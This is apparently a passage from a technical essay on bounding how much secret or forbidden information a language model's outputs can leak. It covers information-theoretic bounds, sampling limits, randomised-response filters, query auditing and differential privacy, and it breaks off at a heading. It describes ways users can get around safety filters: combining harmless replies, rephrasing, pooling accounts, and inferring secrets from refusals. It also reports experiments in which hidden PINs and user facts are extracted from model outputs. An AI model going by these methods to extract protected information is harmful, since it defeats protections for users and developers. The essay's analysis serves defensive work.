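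Another experiment tested whether a yes-or-no secret leaked while Claude Opus 4.6 carried out routine tasks. The secret was whether a certain fact about a user, such as a health condition, was in the context. The trained reader flagged the fact as present in 64% of cases where it was present and 32% where it was absent. A second model that checked only for explicit mentions flagged it in 8% and 2%, respectively. If the fact is equally likely to be present or absent, each of the trained reader's verdicts gives about 0.07 bits of information about it. If every fact leaked at this rate and the outputs were independent, the limits of Kazemi and colleagues imply that 99% reliability would take between 19 and 73 verdicts. But facts probably leak at different rates, and a user cannot learn one that never affects the output, however many outputs they see. The test covered only one user's profile.

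These measurements can't be used as I in the Fano bound, because they are only lower limits on the leak. For example, at 0.49 bits per reply, a user would need at least 23 replies to find a four-digit number with 90% reliability. If a better reader could get 1 bit from each reply, the minimum would fall to 11.

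## Why leakage from a generative model is hard to bound

To turn the Fano bound into a guarantee, a developer needs a limit on how much each answer can leak to any reader. For a language model that writes free text, the usual methods either give a limit too high to be useful or give none.

### Counting the possible answers

Issa and colleagues prove that the maximal leakage of an answer cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so an answer of 500 tokens can carry up to about 8,300 bits. Picking out one secret from a million takes only about 20 bits, so this limit, like the one for the 450-word story earlier, is correct but far too high to be useful.

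Shortening the answers barely helps, since two tokens are enough to identify one value out of a million. To keep a user's chance of guessing that value from rising above one in a thousand, the developer would have to restrict the model to 1,000 possible answers, fewer than it can give with a single token.

Real answers are much more predictable than random strings of tokens. If a model's text has an entropy of 1 bit per token, a 500-token answer has 500 bits, and its mutual information with the secret cannot be higher than that. But most of those 500 bits are ordinary variation in wording. To get a useful limit, the developer has to subtract this variation:

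I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the randomness left in the answer once the secret is fixed. An upper limit on the leak therefore requires a *lower* limit on this randomness, which is hard to prove.

### Calculating the leak from the parameters

A developer who has the model's parameters can compute any single entry of the channel table. They multiply the probabilities the model gives to each token, which yields the probability of the whole answer for a given prompt and context. But the table has 100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ columns, and nobody has a usable formula for how a large network's whole answer distribution depends on the secret. The field of *quantitative information flow* had this problem before language models. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) notes that a system is often too complicated, or depends too much on unknown factors, for anyone to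 compute its channel exactly.

Some programs search part of the table. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token. Its method uses signals inside the model to steer the search towards harmful answers, then adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true probability of harm is at least this sum and may be higher, so the method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

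*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives both a lower and an upper limit on the chance that a model obeys a rule. Its program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer and checks each finished answer against the rule. The lower limit is the total probability of the answers that pass, and the upper limit adds the probability of everything still unresolved. On models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the program proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sampling method did with the same budget.

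This approach fails on long, varied text. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, no 500-token answer has a probability above 0.9⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²³. The program could check answers for years and still leave nearly all the probability unresolved.

Leakage is also harder to check than a rule. A program can check whether an answer contains a PIN, but the leak depends on how the probabilities of all answers change from one PIN to another. Suppose a developer computed the probabilities of answers that make up 99% of the total for each of 10,000 PINs, and found that these probabilities were the same for every PIN. The remaining 1% could still go to different answers for every PIN. That would add 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the sum of the column maxima, which allows a maximal leakage of 6.7 bits, half the information in the PIN.

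Work on more general proofs has not reached this problem. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The proof covers a specially constructed version of the model and a stated set of prompts, and the paper reports a counterexample outside that set. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average output from its parameters with less computation than sampling, but only for simple, untrained networks with random parameters.

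Leakage capacity is infinite if any answer is possible under one value of the secret and impossible under another. This can easily happen in systems that always choose the most likely token or exclude unlikely ones, since the secret may change which tokens can be chosen. If every token stays possible, the capacity is finite for answers of limited length, but the changes in token probability multiply over the answer. A secret that changes each token's probability by a factor of at most 1.1 can change the probability of a 500-token answer by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 69 bits.

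### What samples can certify

Instead of analysing the model, a developer can run it many times and estimate the leak from the results. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on what such estimates can establish. They consider any method that takes N independent pairs of secret and answer and reports a lower limit on the mutual information. The method must be right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the reported figure is no higher than

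2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

With N samples, the method can hardly ever certify more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits. For 10,000 samples, this limit is about 34 bits. Certifying b bits takes at least about 2^((b − 7.2)/2) samples, so every two additional bits double the number needed. Certifying 100 bits would take at least about 90 trillion samples.

The proof depends on how rarely samples repeat. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so any lower limit on mutual information is also a lower limit on entropy, and it is enough to find how large a lower limit on entropy a method can guarantee from N samples. Given a source with a vast number of possible values, we can build a second source by keeping the kN² most probable values, where k is a constant, and replacing the rest with kN² values that share the remaining probability equally. The new source has 2kN² values, so its entropy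 is at most log₂(2kN²). In N draws from either source, the rarer values almost never appear twice, just as a small group of people seldom includes two with the same birthday. A method that relies on counting repeats therefore cannot distinguish the sources. Since it must not overstate the entropy of the new source, it cannot report more than log₂(2kN²) for the original.

Estimates without a guarantee can come closer to the true value than guaranteed lower limits. McAllester and Stratos train one predictor for the answers alone and another for the answers given the secret, then subtract the second entropy estimate from the first. In a test with batches of 128 samples and a true value of 153 bits, this gave 150 bits, while a common method that reports a lower limit stopped at log₂ 128 = 7 bits. For English sentences and their German translations, it gave 55 bits. For sentences paired at random,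 where the true value is 0, it gave −2.6 bits, which shows that the estimate can be too low. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) also finds that estimates level off when the true value is high.

The theorem restricts lower limits on the leak, which hardly matters for a short secret. A PIN contains 13.3 bits, well under 34, so the theorem does not rule out a proof that a model leaks it. But a safety claim needs an upper limit on the leak, which requires an upper limit on H(Y), the entropy of the answers, and a lower limit on H(Y | X). Samples can give a good upper limit on H(Y), but the theorem's argument also restricts lower limits on H(Y | X). If the answers contain 500 bits of ordinary variation, 10,000 samples for each value of the secret can certify only about 34 of them. The upper limit on the leak is then about 466 bits, far more than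 the 13.3 bits in a PIN, so it does not rule out that the model leaks the whole PIN.

Comparing the samples directly runs into the same problem. Suppose the secret is a yes or a no, and each value has a set of 10³⁰ texts from which the model picks its answer at random. An answer reveals nothing if the two sets are identical, but if they have no text in common, one answer reveals the secret to anyone who knows which texts are in which set. A tester who collects a million answers for each value will almost certainly see no text twice in either case, because repeats become common only after about 10¹⁵ answers. The tester could look for a pattern in the texts, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

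Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, study how to test the claim that a program gives nearly the same output probabilities for any two datasets differing in one record. No number of runs is enough to verify the strict form of this claim if the tester can only run the program. Verifying a weaker form, which allows a small probability of failure, takes nearly as many runs as there are possible outputs. If the owner also supplies a full list of output probabilities, which the tester need not trust, the test takes roughly the square root of that many runs. For 500-token answers, that would still be about 10¹²⁵⁰ runs.

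They also prove that verifying a privacy claim is at least as hard as breaking a program that violates it. If a tester can verify the claim with some number of runs, the same number is enough to tell two neighbouring datasets apart in any program that falls clearly short of the claim, so a guarantee that a tester can verify quickly is weak.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method can estimate leakage capacity from samples without assumptions about the distributions, however low the required accuracy and confidence. The answer with the largest ratio may be so rare that it never appears in the samples.

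### Rare answers that reveal everything

Suppose a developer tests a prompt 10,000 times and finds nothing revealing. How often could the model still give a revealing answer? Nazeri and colleagues use a standard formula for this case. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its probability is at most

1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

where α sets the permitted risk of error. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were that high, a run of 10,000 clean answers would still happen 5% of the time.

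A user who sent the prompt 1,000 times would then have a 26% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. If each revealing answer states a secret with a million equally likely values, the mutual information is only 0.006 bits per answer. Yet a single answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in a million to about 301 in a million, which is a maximal leakage of 8.2 bits.

The upper limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of tests, so ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which are too rare for ordinary sampling but can become nearly certain to appear when a widely used model gives enough answers.

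More efficient sampling can reduce the computation needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts computation towards unfinished answers that look likely to end in the event of interest. The resulting estimate isn't a guaranteed upper limit on that probability. The method also requires someone to specify the event, and a developer may not know what a revealing answer looks like.

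Any figure of this kind applies only to the prompts tested, or at best to the distribution they came from. It doesn't cover a user who searches for a revealing prompt, because that user isn't choosing at random from the distribution. The figure also depends on the sampling settings. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one prompt at two levels of randomness, they found no harmful answers at the lower level and four at the higher.

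Issa and colleagues work out how many samples it takes to estimate maximal leakage itself. Let |X| and |Y| be the numbers of possible secrets and answers, and let θ be a known minimum for the probability of any possible secret. Up to constant factors, the number needed to reach a fixed accuracy is at least

|Y| / (θ ln |Y|)

and |Y| ln |X| / θ is enough. For a random PIN and a menu of 1,000 answers, these formulas give 1.4 million and 92 million. For free text, |Y| alone puts the number out of reach.

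Without a known minimum θ, no number of samples is enough to bound maximal leakage, because it counts every possible value of the secret equally, however improbable. A value that has not come up in testing might produce answers that no other value produces, and the samples would not show this.

### Reading the answers

Developers often have a person or another model read each answer and block those that disclose the secret. This stops plain disclosures but doesn't limit the leak, because the reader judges what the answer says, and the secret can also affect how the model says it. Fairoze and colleagues point out that length, formatting and style can all vary with a secret that the text never mentions. Word choice can also vary with the secret. When Holtzman and West told a model to hide the word "patience", it wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture.

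Even a strict filter may remove little of the information. In one test, Bhardwaj and colleagues had a model write lists of random numbers while it held one of four PINs or none. They identified the correct one of these five cases from a single list 77% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. After they discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit, their success rate stayed above 73%.

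Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that no general algorithm can decide what a text conveys, because a text can describe a computer program and Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that determines the behaviour of every program. Real computers have limited memory, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

### Systems that are easier to bound

Issa and colleagues recommend considering ease of analysis when designing a system. Their example is the memory controller, the part of a computer chip that manages access to memory. Delays in that access can leak one program's secrets to another. They prefer a controller that engineers can analyze mathematically to one with complicated rules that people only believe to be secure.

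The simplest way to bound leakage from a language model is to restrict it to a small set of possible answers. If a system can return only one of four options, always in the same format and after the same delay, each answer leaks at most 2 bits, whatever happens inside the model. The developer must still limit the number of questions, because ten answers could carry the 20 bits needed to identify one secret among a million possibilities.

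Adding random noise of a known size also makes a bound possible, because the developer then knows part of the channel exactly. Gorla and colleagues show that a tester can estimate leakage capacity from samples if the output probabilities vary smoothly within a fixed range, as they do with some standard kinds of noise. The tester has to know how smoothly they vary, and a supplier who lies about this can make a leaky system pass.

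However, noise is not always the most efficient way to hide detail. Suppose a system must publish a long series of fair coin tosses and may get 11% of them wrong. By the results of Issa and colleagues, changing each toss independently with a probability of 11% gives a maximal leakage of 0.83 bits per toss. The system can reduce this to about 0.5 bits, with the same share of errors, by keeping a limited list of series and publishing one that is close enough to the truth.

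A developer who has the model's parameters can bound the leak more easily if the secret is precisely marked. Suppose the secret is a PIN at a known place in the context, every PIN is equally likely, and the rest of the context stays the same. For any answer, the developer can insert each of the 10,000 possible PINs and compute the answer's probability. Bayes' rule then gives the exact posterior over PINs. Bhardwaj and colleagues use such probabilities to find the PIN, but a developer can use them to bound the leak. The KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is always between 0 and 13.3 bits, and its average over all answers is the mutual information. With 10,000 sampled answers, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average, gives an upper limit on the mutual information only 0.16 bits above the measured average, with 95% confidence.

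This limit holds even for a reader with unlimited computing power, because the posteriors are exact. It avoids the difficulty with H(Y | X) because the developer knows the probability of each sampled answer and doesn't have to infer it from repeats. But it bounds only the average leak. Even if all 10,000 answers left every PIN equally likely, unseen answers with a total probability of 3 in 10,000 could state the PIN, which would make the maximal leakage 2 bits.

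The calculation takes 100 million probability computations for a single prompt, and a guarantee for many queries would have to cover every prompt after every possible history. The calculation also requires swapping the secret for another value, which for a training record would mean retraining the model each time. If the secret is a fact the model has learned about the world, there is no marked place where the developer could insert a different value, and the model may be able to infer the fact from others.

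## A proposed limit on leaking forbidden knowledge and what it costs

A user may be able to work out a forbidden fact from several model outputs that are each allowed. Safety tests usually miss this because they check whether any single output is forbidden. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, Glukhov and four co-authors propose a limit on what such a user can infer. They start from the user's beliefs, so they don't have to swap the fact for another value, as the PIN calculation did. In their experiments, replies from models with safety filters still made a reader more confident of the correct answers to questions that the filters would block.

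### Counting only forbidden answers

The developer first names a set of forbidden questions and, for each one, a set A of forbidden answers. Take one such answer. If the user gives it probability p₀ before the conversation and p afterwards, its *impermissible information leakage* is

p · log₂( p / p₀ )

If a question has several forbidden answers, the total leakage is the sum of their leakages. The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by p because the user ends up nearly certain in the first case and still very doubtful in the second, so the leakages become 2.85 bits and 0.03 bits.

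Leakage can also be negative. If a conversation lowers the user's belief in the forbidden answer from 50% to 25%, the leakage is −0.25 bits. If it lowers that belief to 0%, the leakage is 0 bits.

The expected leakage is an average over the replies Y that the user might get, where X is the true answer to the forbidden question:

I_A(X; Y) = Σ p(y) Σ p(a | y) log₂ ( p(a | y) / p(a) )

The inner sum runs over the forbidden answers a. If it ran over all answers, the formula would give mutual information. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the permitted answers because a developer has no reason to stop a user from becoming sure of one. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, one of them forbidden. A reply that makes the user certain of a permitted answer removes 2 bits of uncertainty, but its impermissible leakage is 0. A model that always states the true answer has a mutual information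 of 2 bits and an expected impermissible leakage of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits.

When X is a fact about the world, p(y) has to be the probability that the user would have given to reply y beforehand, because the proofs combine p(y) with the user's beliefs in one joint distribution. A forbidden answer that the user considers unlikely therefore adds little to the expected leakage. Suppose a user gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and the model truthfully states whether it is correct. The expected leakage is 0.001 × log₂ 1000 ≈ 0.01 bits. But if the answer is correct, the user becomes certain of it, and that conversation leaks 9.97 bits. With only one forbidden answer, the expected leakage cannot exceed 0.53 bits, even if the model always discloses it.

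Averaging over the replies the model would actually give would count all 9.97 bits, but measured this way, two replies together can leak more than the sum of their separate leakages. Suppose the same user reads two independent replies, each 30 times more likely if the forbidden answer is correct. Either reply alone raises the user's belief in that answer from 0.1% to 2.9%, a leakage of 0.14 bits. Together they raise it to 47%, a leakage of 4.2 bits.

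### A limit for k replies

Under a *(k, ε) limit*, the expected leakage from k replies is at most ε for every set of k queries and every prior in a collection that the developer has chosen. Nobody can check all sets of k queries, because their number grows far too fast. Glukhov and colleagues therefore start from a limit of ε on single replies and derive one for k replies, assuming the user sends each query in a fresh conversation:

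I_A(X; Y₁, …, Yₖ) ≤ kε + Σ I_A(Yⱼ; Y₁, …, Yⱼ₋₁ | X)

The sum from j = 2 to k measures how much each reply still depends on the earlier ones once X is fixed. This is the dependence term from the earlier formula for the gain from a new answer. The theorem leaves out that formula's overlap term, which is safe for mutual information because the overlap can only reduce the gain.

In the two-coin example, suppose that "match" and "no match" are both forbidden conclusions. Each toss alone leaks 0 bits, so kε can be 0 for these two replies, and the extra term is 1 bit. The formula gives the correct total, but it doesn't help a developer who has measured only single replies, because the whole leak is in the extra term.

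Glukhov and colleagues note that the extra term disappears if the replies are independent given X, or if X determines them. Always giving the same reply to the same question is not enough to remove the term. The two tosses determine the replies about the coins, but whether the tosses match does not determine either reply. When separately harmless replies combine into a forbidden conclusion, each usually depends on details that the conclusion does not determine.

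The theorem is also false as stated if some answers are permitted. Suppose one forbidden and one permitted answer are equally likely. Two replies show independent coin tosses if the forbidden answer is correct, and the same toss if the permitted answer is correct. Each reply alone leaks nothing, and the replies are independent given the forbidden answer, so the formula gives a limit of 0. But two different results prove that the forbidden answer is correct, and the expected leakage from the pair is 0.104 bits. The error is in the last step of the proof, which drops the overlap term. Here that term is a sum over forbidden answers only, so it can be negative, and dropping it is then invalid.

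Even if replies are fully independent given X, adding up the limits on single replies may not bound the total leak when those limits cover only the user's initial beliefs. Suppose a user is 90% sure of the forbidden answer, and each reply confirms it half the time if it is correct and never otherwise. The expected leakage from one reply is 0.0065 bits, so by addition five replies would leak at most 0.033 bits. They leak 0.075 bits, because a user who has seen several replies without a confirmation begins to doubt the answer, and a later confirmation then reveals more.

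The chain rule does hold for the expected leakage, which allows a repair. If no reply can leak more than ε, whatever the history and the user's beliefs at that point, then k replies leak at most kε. Bounding mutual information under adaptive queries required the same condition.

### Letting replies through at random

To enforce a limit, Glukhov and colleagues adapt *randomised response*, a survey method in which random answers protect the people questioned. Their filter passes the model's reply on with probability t and otherwise returns a safe text, such as an empty reply. They set

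t = ε / (largest expected leakage of one unfiltered reply)

or t = 1 if the ratio is above 1. The filter chooses at random without regard to the reply, so a blank carries no information about the forbidden answer. Filtering therefore multiplies the expected leakage by t. The model must not send blanks for reasons of its own, however. If it tends to do so when a certain answer is correct, a blank becomes evidence.

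Suppose one unfiltered reply can leak 2 bits, and the developer allows 0.1 bits in total over 50 replies. Even if the extra term is zero, each reply may leak only 0.1 / 50 = 0.002 bits, which gives t = 0.002 / 2 = 0.001. The filter passes one reply in a thousand, so someone who asks 50 questions has a 95% chance of getting only blank replies.

Allowing fewer questions does not make the model more useful in total. With a limit of ten questions, the filter could pass one reply in 200, but the user could still expect only 0.05 replies, the same as with 50 questions and one reply in 1,000. The expected number of replies is the total leak allowance divided by the leak of one reply, or 0.1 / 2.

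The most a single reply can leak is very hard to calculate for free text, but the developer only needs an upper bound. If a question has n ≥ 3 forbidden answers, the expected leakage of any set of replies is at most log₂ n bits. For a million forbidden answers the bound is about 20 bits, so the filter in the example would pass one reply in 10,000.

Setting t from this ceiling also makes the extra term unnecessary. The user learns something only if at least one reply gets through. The probability of that is at most kt, and the user can then learn at most log₂ n bits on average. The expected leakage is therefore at most k · t · log₂ n = kε, even if the user combines harmless replies or adapts the questions. The proof relies only on the filter's randomness, so it doesn't depend on how the model works.

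This still limits only the average leakage. Suppose all million answers are equally likely beforehand and every unfiltered reply states the correct one. Over 50 questions, the user has a 0.5% chance of receiving such a reply. The expected leakage stays within 0.1 bits, but the user's chance of naming the right answer rises by a factor of 5,000, from one in a million to one in 200. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to limit maximal leakage instead, which would make the filter even stricter.

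A user can also resend a question in case the filter passes the reply this time. The limit on k replies already covers this, but each repeat counts as one of the k. The developer could save the outcome for each question and return it every time. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains why this may fail for databases. Differently worded queries can be equivalent, and if the query language is rich enough, no algorithm can recognise every equivalent pair. A user of a language model can likewise rephrase a question in any number of ways.

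### What an honest user can still learn

If a blank is worth nothing to an honest user, the filter reduces the expected usefulness of a reply to a fraction t of what it was. In the first example, the user loses 99.9% of it. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper limit on usefulness for any filter that keeps the impermissible leakage of a reply below ε. Let U be what an honest user wants to know, and X the answer to a forbidden question. Then

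I(U; Y) ≤ ε + H(U | X) + I_P(X; Y)

where P is the set of permitted answers to the forbidden question. The inequality holds for every forbidden question and every prior considered, so the smallest value of the right side is the limit.

The proof uses the chain rule. What a reply reveals about U cannot exceed what it reveals about U and X together, which is

I(X; Y) + I(U; Y | X)

The information about X has a forbidden part, which is at most ε, and a permitted part, I_P(X; Y). Once X is known, the reply can reveal at most H(U | X) more about U, which is the uncertainty that remains.

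For example, suppose an honest user wants to know which of 16 equally likely values is correct, a 4-bit question. Suppose also that the answer to a forbidden question would narrow the 16 values to two, and that all answers to that question are forbidden. H(U | X) is then 1 bit and I_P(X; Y) is 0. With ε at 0.002 bits, a filter that obeys the limit can give the user at most 1.002 of the 4 bits. If the forbidden answer settled the honest question, the user could get at most 0.002 bits. If the two questions were unrelated, H(U | X) would be 4 bits, and the theorem would impose no restriction.

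Limiting leaks conflicts most with usefulness when honest and dishonest users need the same facts. Someone who has to store chemicals safely may ask about the same reaction as someone who wants to cause it. Adding another forbidden question can lower the limit on usefulness but never raise it, because it adds another inequality that has to hold.

The theorem does not guarantee that a filter can reach the limit. Randomised response with t = 0.001 would give the honest user only 0.004 of the 4 bits, even on an unrelated subject. A developer could filter only the answers to questions near a forbidden subject and answer all others normally. The developer would then need a separate limit on the leak from the unfiltered answers, and the two-coin example shows why it may not be safe to exempt a question from the filter just because it looks unrelated.

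### What the developer has to know in advance

The guarantee covers only the questions and answers on the developer's list, so it may not hold for a forbidden question the developer left out, however strictly the filter treats the others. Glukhov and colleagues allow a set of forbidden answers to be very large, such as all texts that contain working malware. Such a set is easy to describe, but it is hard to calculate the probability a user assigns to each text in it.

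The developer also needs to know what users might already believe. An example by Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a university lecture on databases, shows how much can depend on this. A database holds four numbers, w, x, y and z, and gives out three sums:

- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If w, x, y and z could be any numbers, many solutions would fit, and the user couldn't work out any of the four. But a user who knows that each number is 0 or 1 can work out all four, because only w = z = 1 and x = y = 0 fits. A limit that covered only users without this knowledge would not account for the leak.

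Covering all possible priors avoids the guesswork but makes the analysis harder. *Statistical Privacy* (2025), which studies queries to databases, states that a precise analysis of the user's gain "looks hopeless" if the prior can be arbitrarily complex. The paper covers only simpler cases and leaves the combination of several queries to later research. With the ceiling log₂ n, randomised response works for every prior, but it requires the small t calculated above.

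Finally, the developer has to count each person's queries. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists two main problems with restricting database queries: the computing effort of tracking past queries, and users who work together to get around the limit. In the example with t = 0.001, one person with 50 questions has a 4.9% chance of receiving at least one reply. Twenty people who share their replies have 1,000 questions and a 63% chance, and the limit on their combined expected leakage rises from 0.1 bits to 2. One person with 20 accounts can do the same. If the developer lowered t to cover groups of 20, honest users would get a reply to only one question in 20,000.

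### When a refusal is informative

Random blocking withholds harmless replies as well as revealing ones. A developer could instead keep a running total of what each user has learned, answer normally, and refuse only when the next reply would exceed the limit. Database researchers call this approach *query auditing*. A program called the auditor checks each new query against the earlier ones and refuses to answer if the combination would reveal something protected.

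A refusal can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a database holds three numbers, a, b and c, and the auditor must not let the user learn any of them. The user asks for the largest of the three and gets 9, then asks for the larger of a and b. If that is also 9, the auditor can say so, because the user still can't tell which of the two is 9 or what c is. If it is less than 9, the answer would prove that c is 9, so the auditor refuses. But a user who knows the rule can work out that the auditor would refuse only in this case, and so learns that c is 9.

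One refusal can expose every record. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, the user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. The answer would reveal a protected value only if it were 5, so the user can infer that all three numbers are 5.

A refusal can also make later answers reveal more. In another of Nissim's examples, all values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any answer that would reveal one of them to within one unit. It refuses to give the sum of d₁ and d₂, so the user can infer that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. It then gives 50 as the sum of d₂ and d₃. d₂ therefore cannot be close to 100, so d₁ and d₂ lie between 0 and 1, and d₃ lies between 49 and 50. The auditor allowed the second answer because it did not account for what its refusal had revealed.

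A limit on a model's leakage can fail in the same way. Suppose the company's new office could be in any of eight cities, whose names are all forbidden answers, and a filter blocks any reply that would leak more than 1 bit. The user asks whether the office will be in Lisbon. A "no" leaks 0.19 bits and a "yes" leaks 3, so the filter blocks only a "yes". The user can then infer from a refusal that the city is Lisbon, so the refusal leaks the same 3 bits as the blocked reply.

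### Refusals that a user could predict

*Simulatable auditing* prevents this leak by basing each decision to answer or refuse only on what the user already knows: the new query and the earlier queries and answers. A program without access to the database could make the same decisions, so a refusal gives the user no new information about the data.

In the example with three numbers, a simulatable auditor must refuse to name the larger of a and b, whatever the three numbers are, because for some values consistent with the earlier answer, naming it would reveal c. In the example with eight cities, the auditor refuses the Lisbon question even though the true answer is a harmless "no" seven times in eight. It can still answer whether the office will be on the coast, since "yes" and "no" both leak exactly 1 bit. That answer brings the user to the limit, so the auditor then refuses any question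 that could reveal more.

*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the same principle to probabilities. Suppose a system protects a person's age by refusing any query whose answer would raise the user's probability for the true age above 15%. If only one possible age would lead to a refusal, refusing reveals that age. To prevent this, the system checks every possible age and refuses if the answer for any of them would raise that age's probability above 15%. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another auditor meant to keep refusals from disclosing information, for mixtures of queries such as sums, maxima and minima.

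An auditor that considers every possible case may have to refuse almost every question. Suppose a hospital database records whether each of 1,000 patients has a condition, and someone asks how many do. The answer would normally reveal little about any one patient, but an answer of 1,000 would reveal that all of them have it. Shmatikov points out that any sum of yes-or-no values carries this risk. A simulatable auditor that allows no risk of disclosure would therefore refuse every such question. To be useful, it has to allow a small probability of disclosure or add noise to its answers.

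For a language model, a simulatable filter would have to consider every reply the model might give if another answer to the forbidden question were correct, and what the user could infer from each. That again requires the whole channel table. Simple rules are easier to make simulatable. A fixed cap on the number of questions qualifies because users can count their own questions. A rule that refuses a subject based on the question alone also qualifies. Randomised response qualifies because its random choice is independent of the reply. A filter that blocks the model's draft if it looks too revealing does not qualify, because its decision depends on text the user has not seen.

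## What differential privacy guarantees over many queries

A hospital can report how many patients have a condition if it adds random noise to the count, whereas an auditor that tolerates no risk of disclosure would refuse to answer. Differential privacy shows how much noise is needed to protect each patient and how the protection weakens as people ask more questions.

### Neighbouring datasets

Two datasets are neighbouring if adding or removing a single record turns one into the other. Let M be a program that answers questions about a dataset with some randomness. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

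Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. The factor e^ε is 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. Researchers call differential privacy *pure* if δ is 0 and *approximate* otherwise. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) describes ε as a "privacy-loss budget" that is small but not negligible.

Values of ε from different papers are not always comparable. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, call two datasets neighbours if they differ in the value of one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition can be as weak as 2ε under theirs. De (2011), in *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, uses powers of 2 instead of e, so an ε of 1 there corresponds to 0.69 here.

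The term δ allows for rare failures and must be very small. A program that ignores every question and publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would publish about ten of them.

### What a user can learn about one record

Suppose the secret is whether a certain person's record is in the dataset. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the user's odds by the ratio of two probabilities, that of the answer with the record present and that of the answer with it absent. Under pure differential privacy this ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε. A user who starts from even odds can therefore become at most

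e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

sure that the record is present, which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, give the corresponding limit on the success rate for approximate differential privacy, 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With δ = 10⁻⁵ the two figures hardly change.

At ε = 1, a user who starts with a probability of 0.1% can reach at most 0.27%. An ε of 10 gives very little protection, because the odds can grow by a factor of 22,026. That can raise a probability of 50% to 99.995%, and one of 0.1% to 96%.

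### Noise on a count

The *Laplace mechanism* achieves pure differential privacy for a count by adding a random number z, drawn with probability density

(ε/2) · e^(−ε|z|)

Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. Suppose the true count is 130 for one dataset and 131 for its neighbour. The density of any published answer y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 130|) in the first case and e^(−ε|y − 131|) in the second. The distances from y to 130 and to 131 differ by at most 1, so the two densities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. If one patient can change the answer to a question by more than 1, the hospital increases the noise in proportion.

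The average size of the noise is 1/ε, however large the dataset is. At ε = 0.1, the average size is 10, and the noise exceeds 30 in size about 5% of the time. An error of 10 is 1% of 1,000 patients but only 0.001% of a million, so large datasets can give accurate statistics with little loss of privacy.

Some sets of counts can be released with the same privacy guarantee as a single count. If the hospital divides its patients into 1,000 separate groups by age and district, each patient affects only one group's count. The hospital can then add independent noise to all 1,000 counts and satisfy the definition with the same ε as for one count. At ε = 1, there is a 95% chance that every noisy count is within 9.9 of its true value.

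### Why the user's knowledge and computing power do not matter

The guarantee limits the ratio between two entries in the same column of the channel table, and this ratio doesn't depend on the user's prior. The hospital can calculate the ratio exactly because it chose the noise distribution. Nobody has a formula for this ratio when the answers are free text from a language model.

The guarantee also holds regardless of the user's computing power, because Bayes' rule gives the conclusions of an ideal reader, and no reader can do better. Cuff and Yu point out that the definition in effect assumes a user who already knows every record but one. The answers can change even this user's odds on the last record by a factor of at most e^ε.

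A program without randomness can offer such a guarantee only if it gives the same answer for every dataset. If it gives different answers for two datasets, we can turn one into the other by adding or removing one record at a time, and at some step the answer must change. A user who knows all the other records can tell from the answer whether that record is present. Programmers also have to implement the noise carefully, because rounding in computer arithmetic can make an answer possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour, which makes the ratio of its probabilities infinite.

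### Adding up the losses

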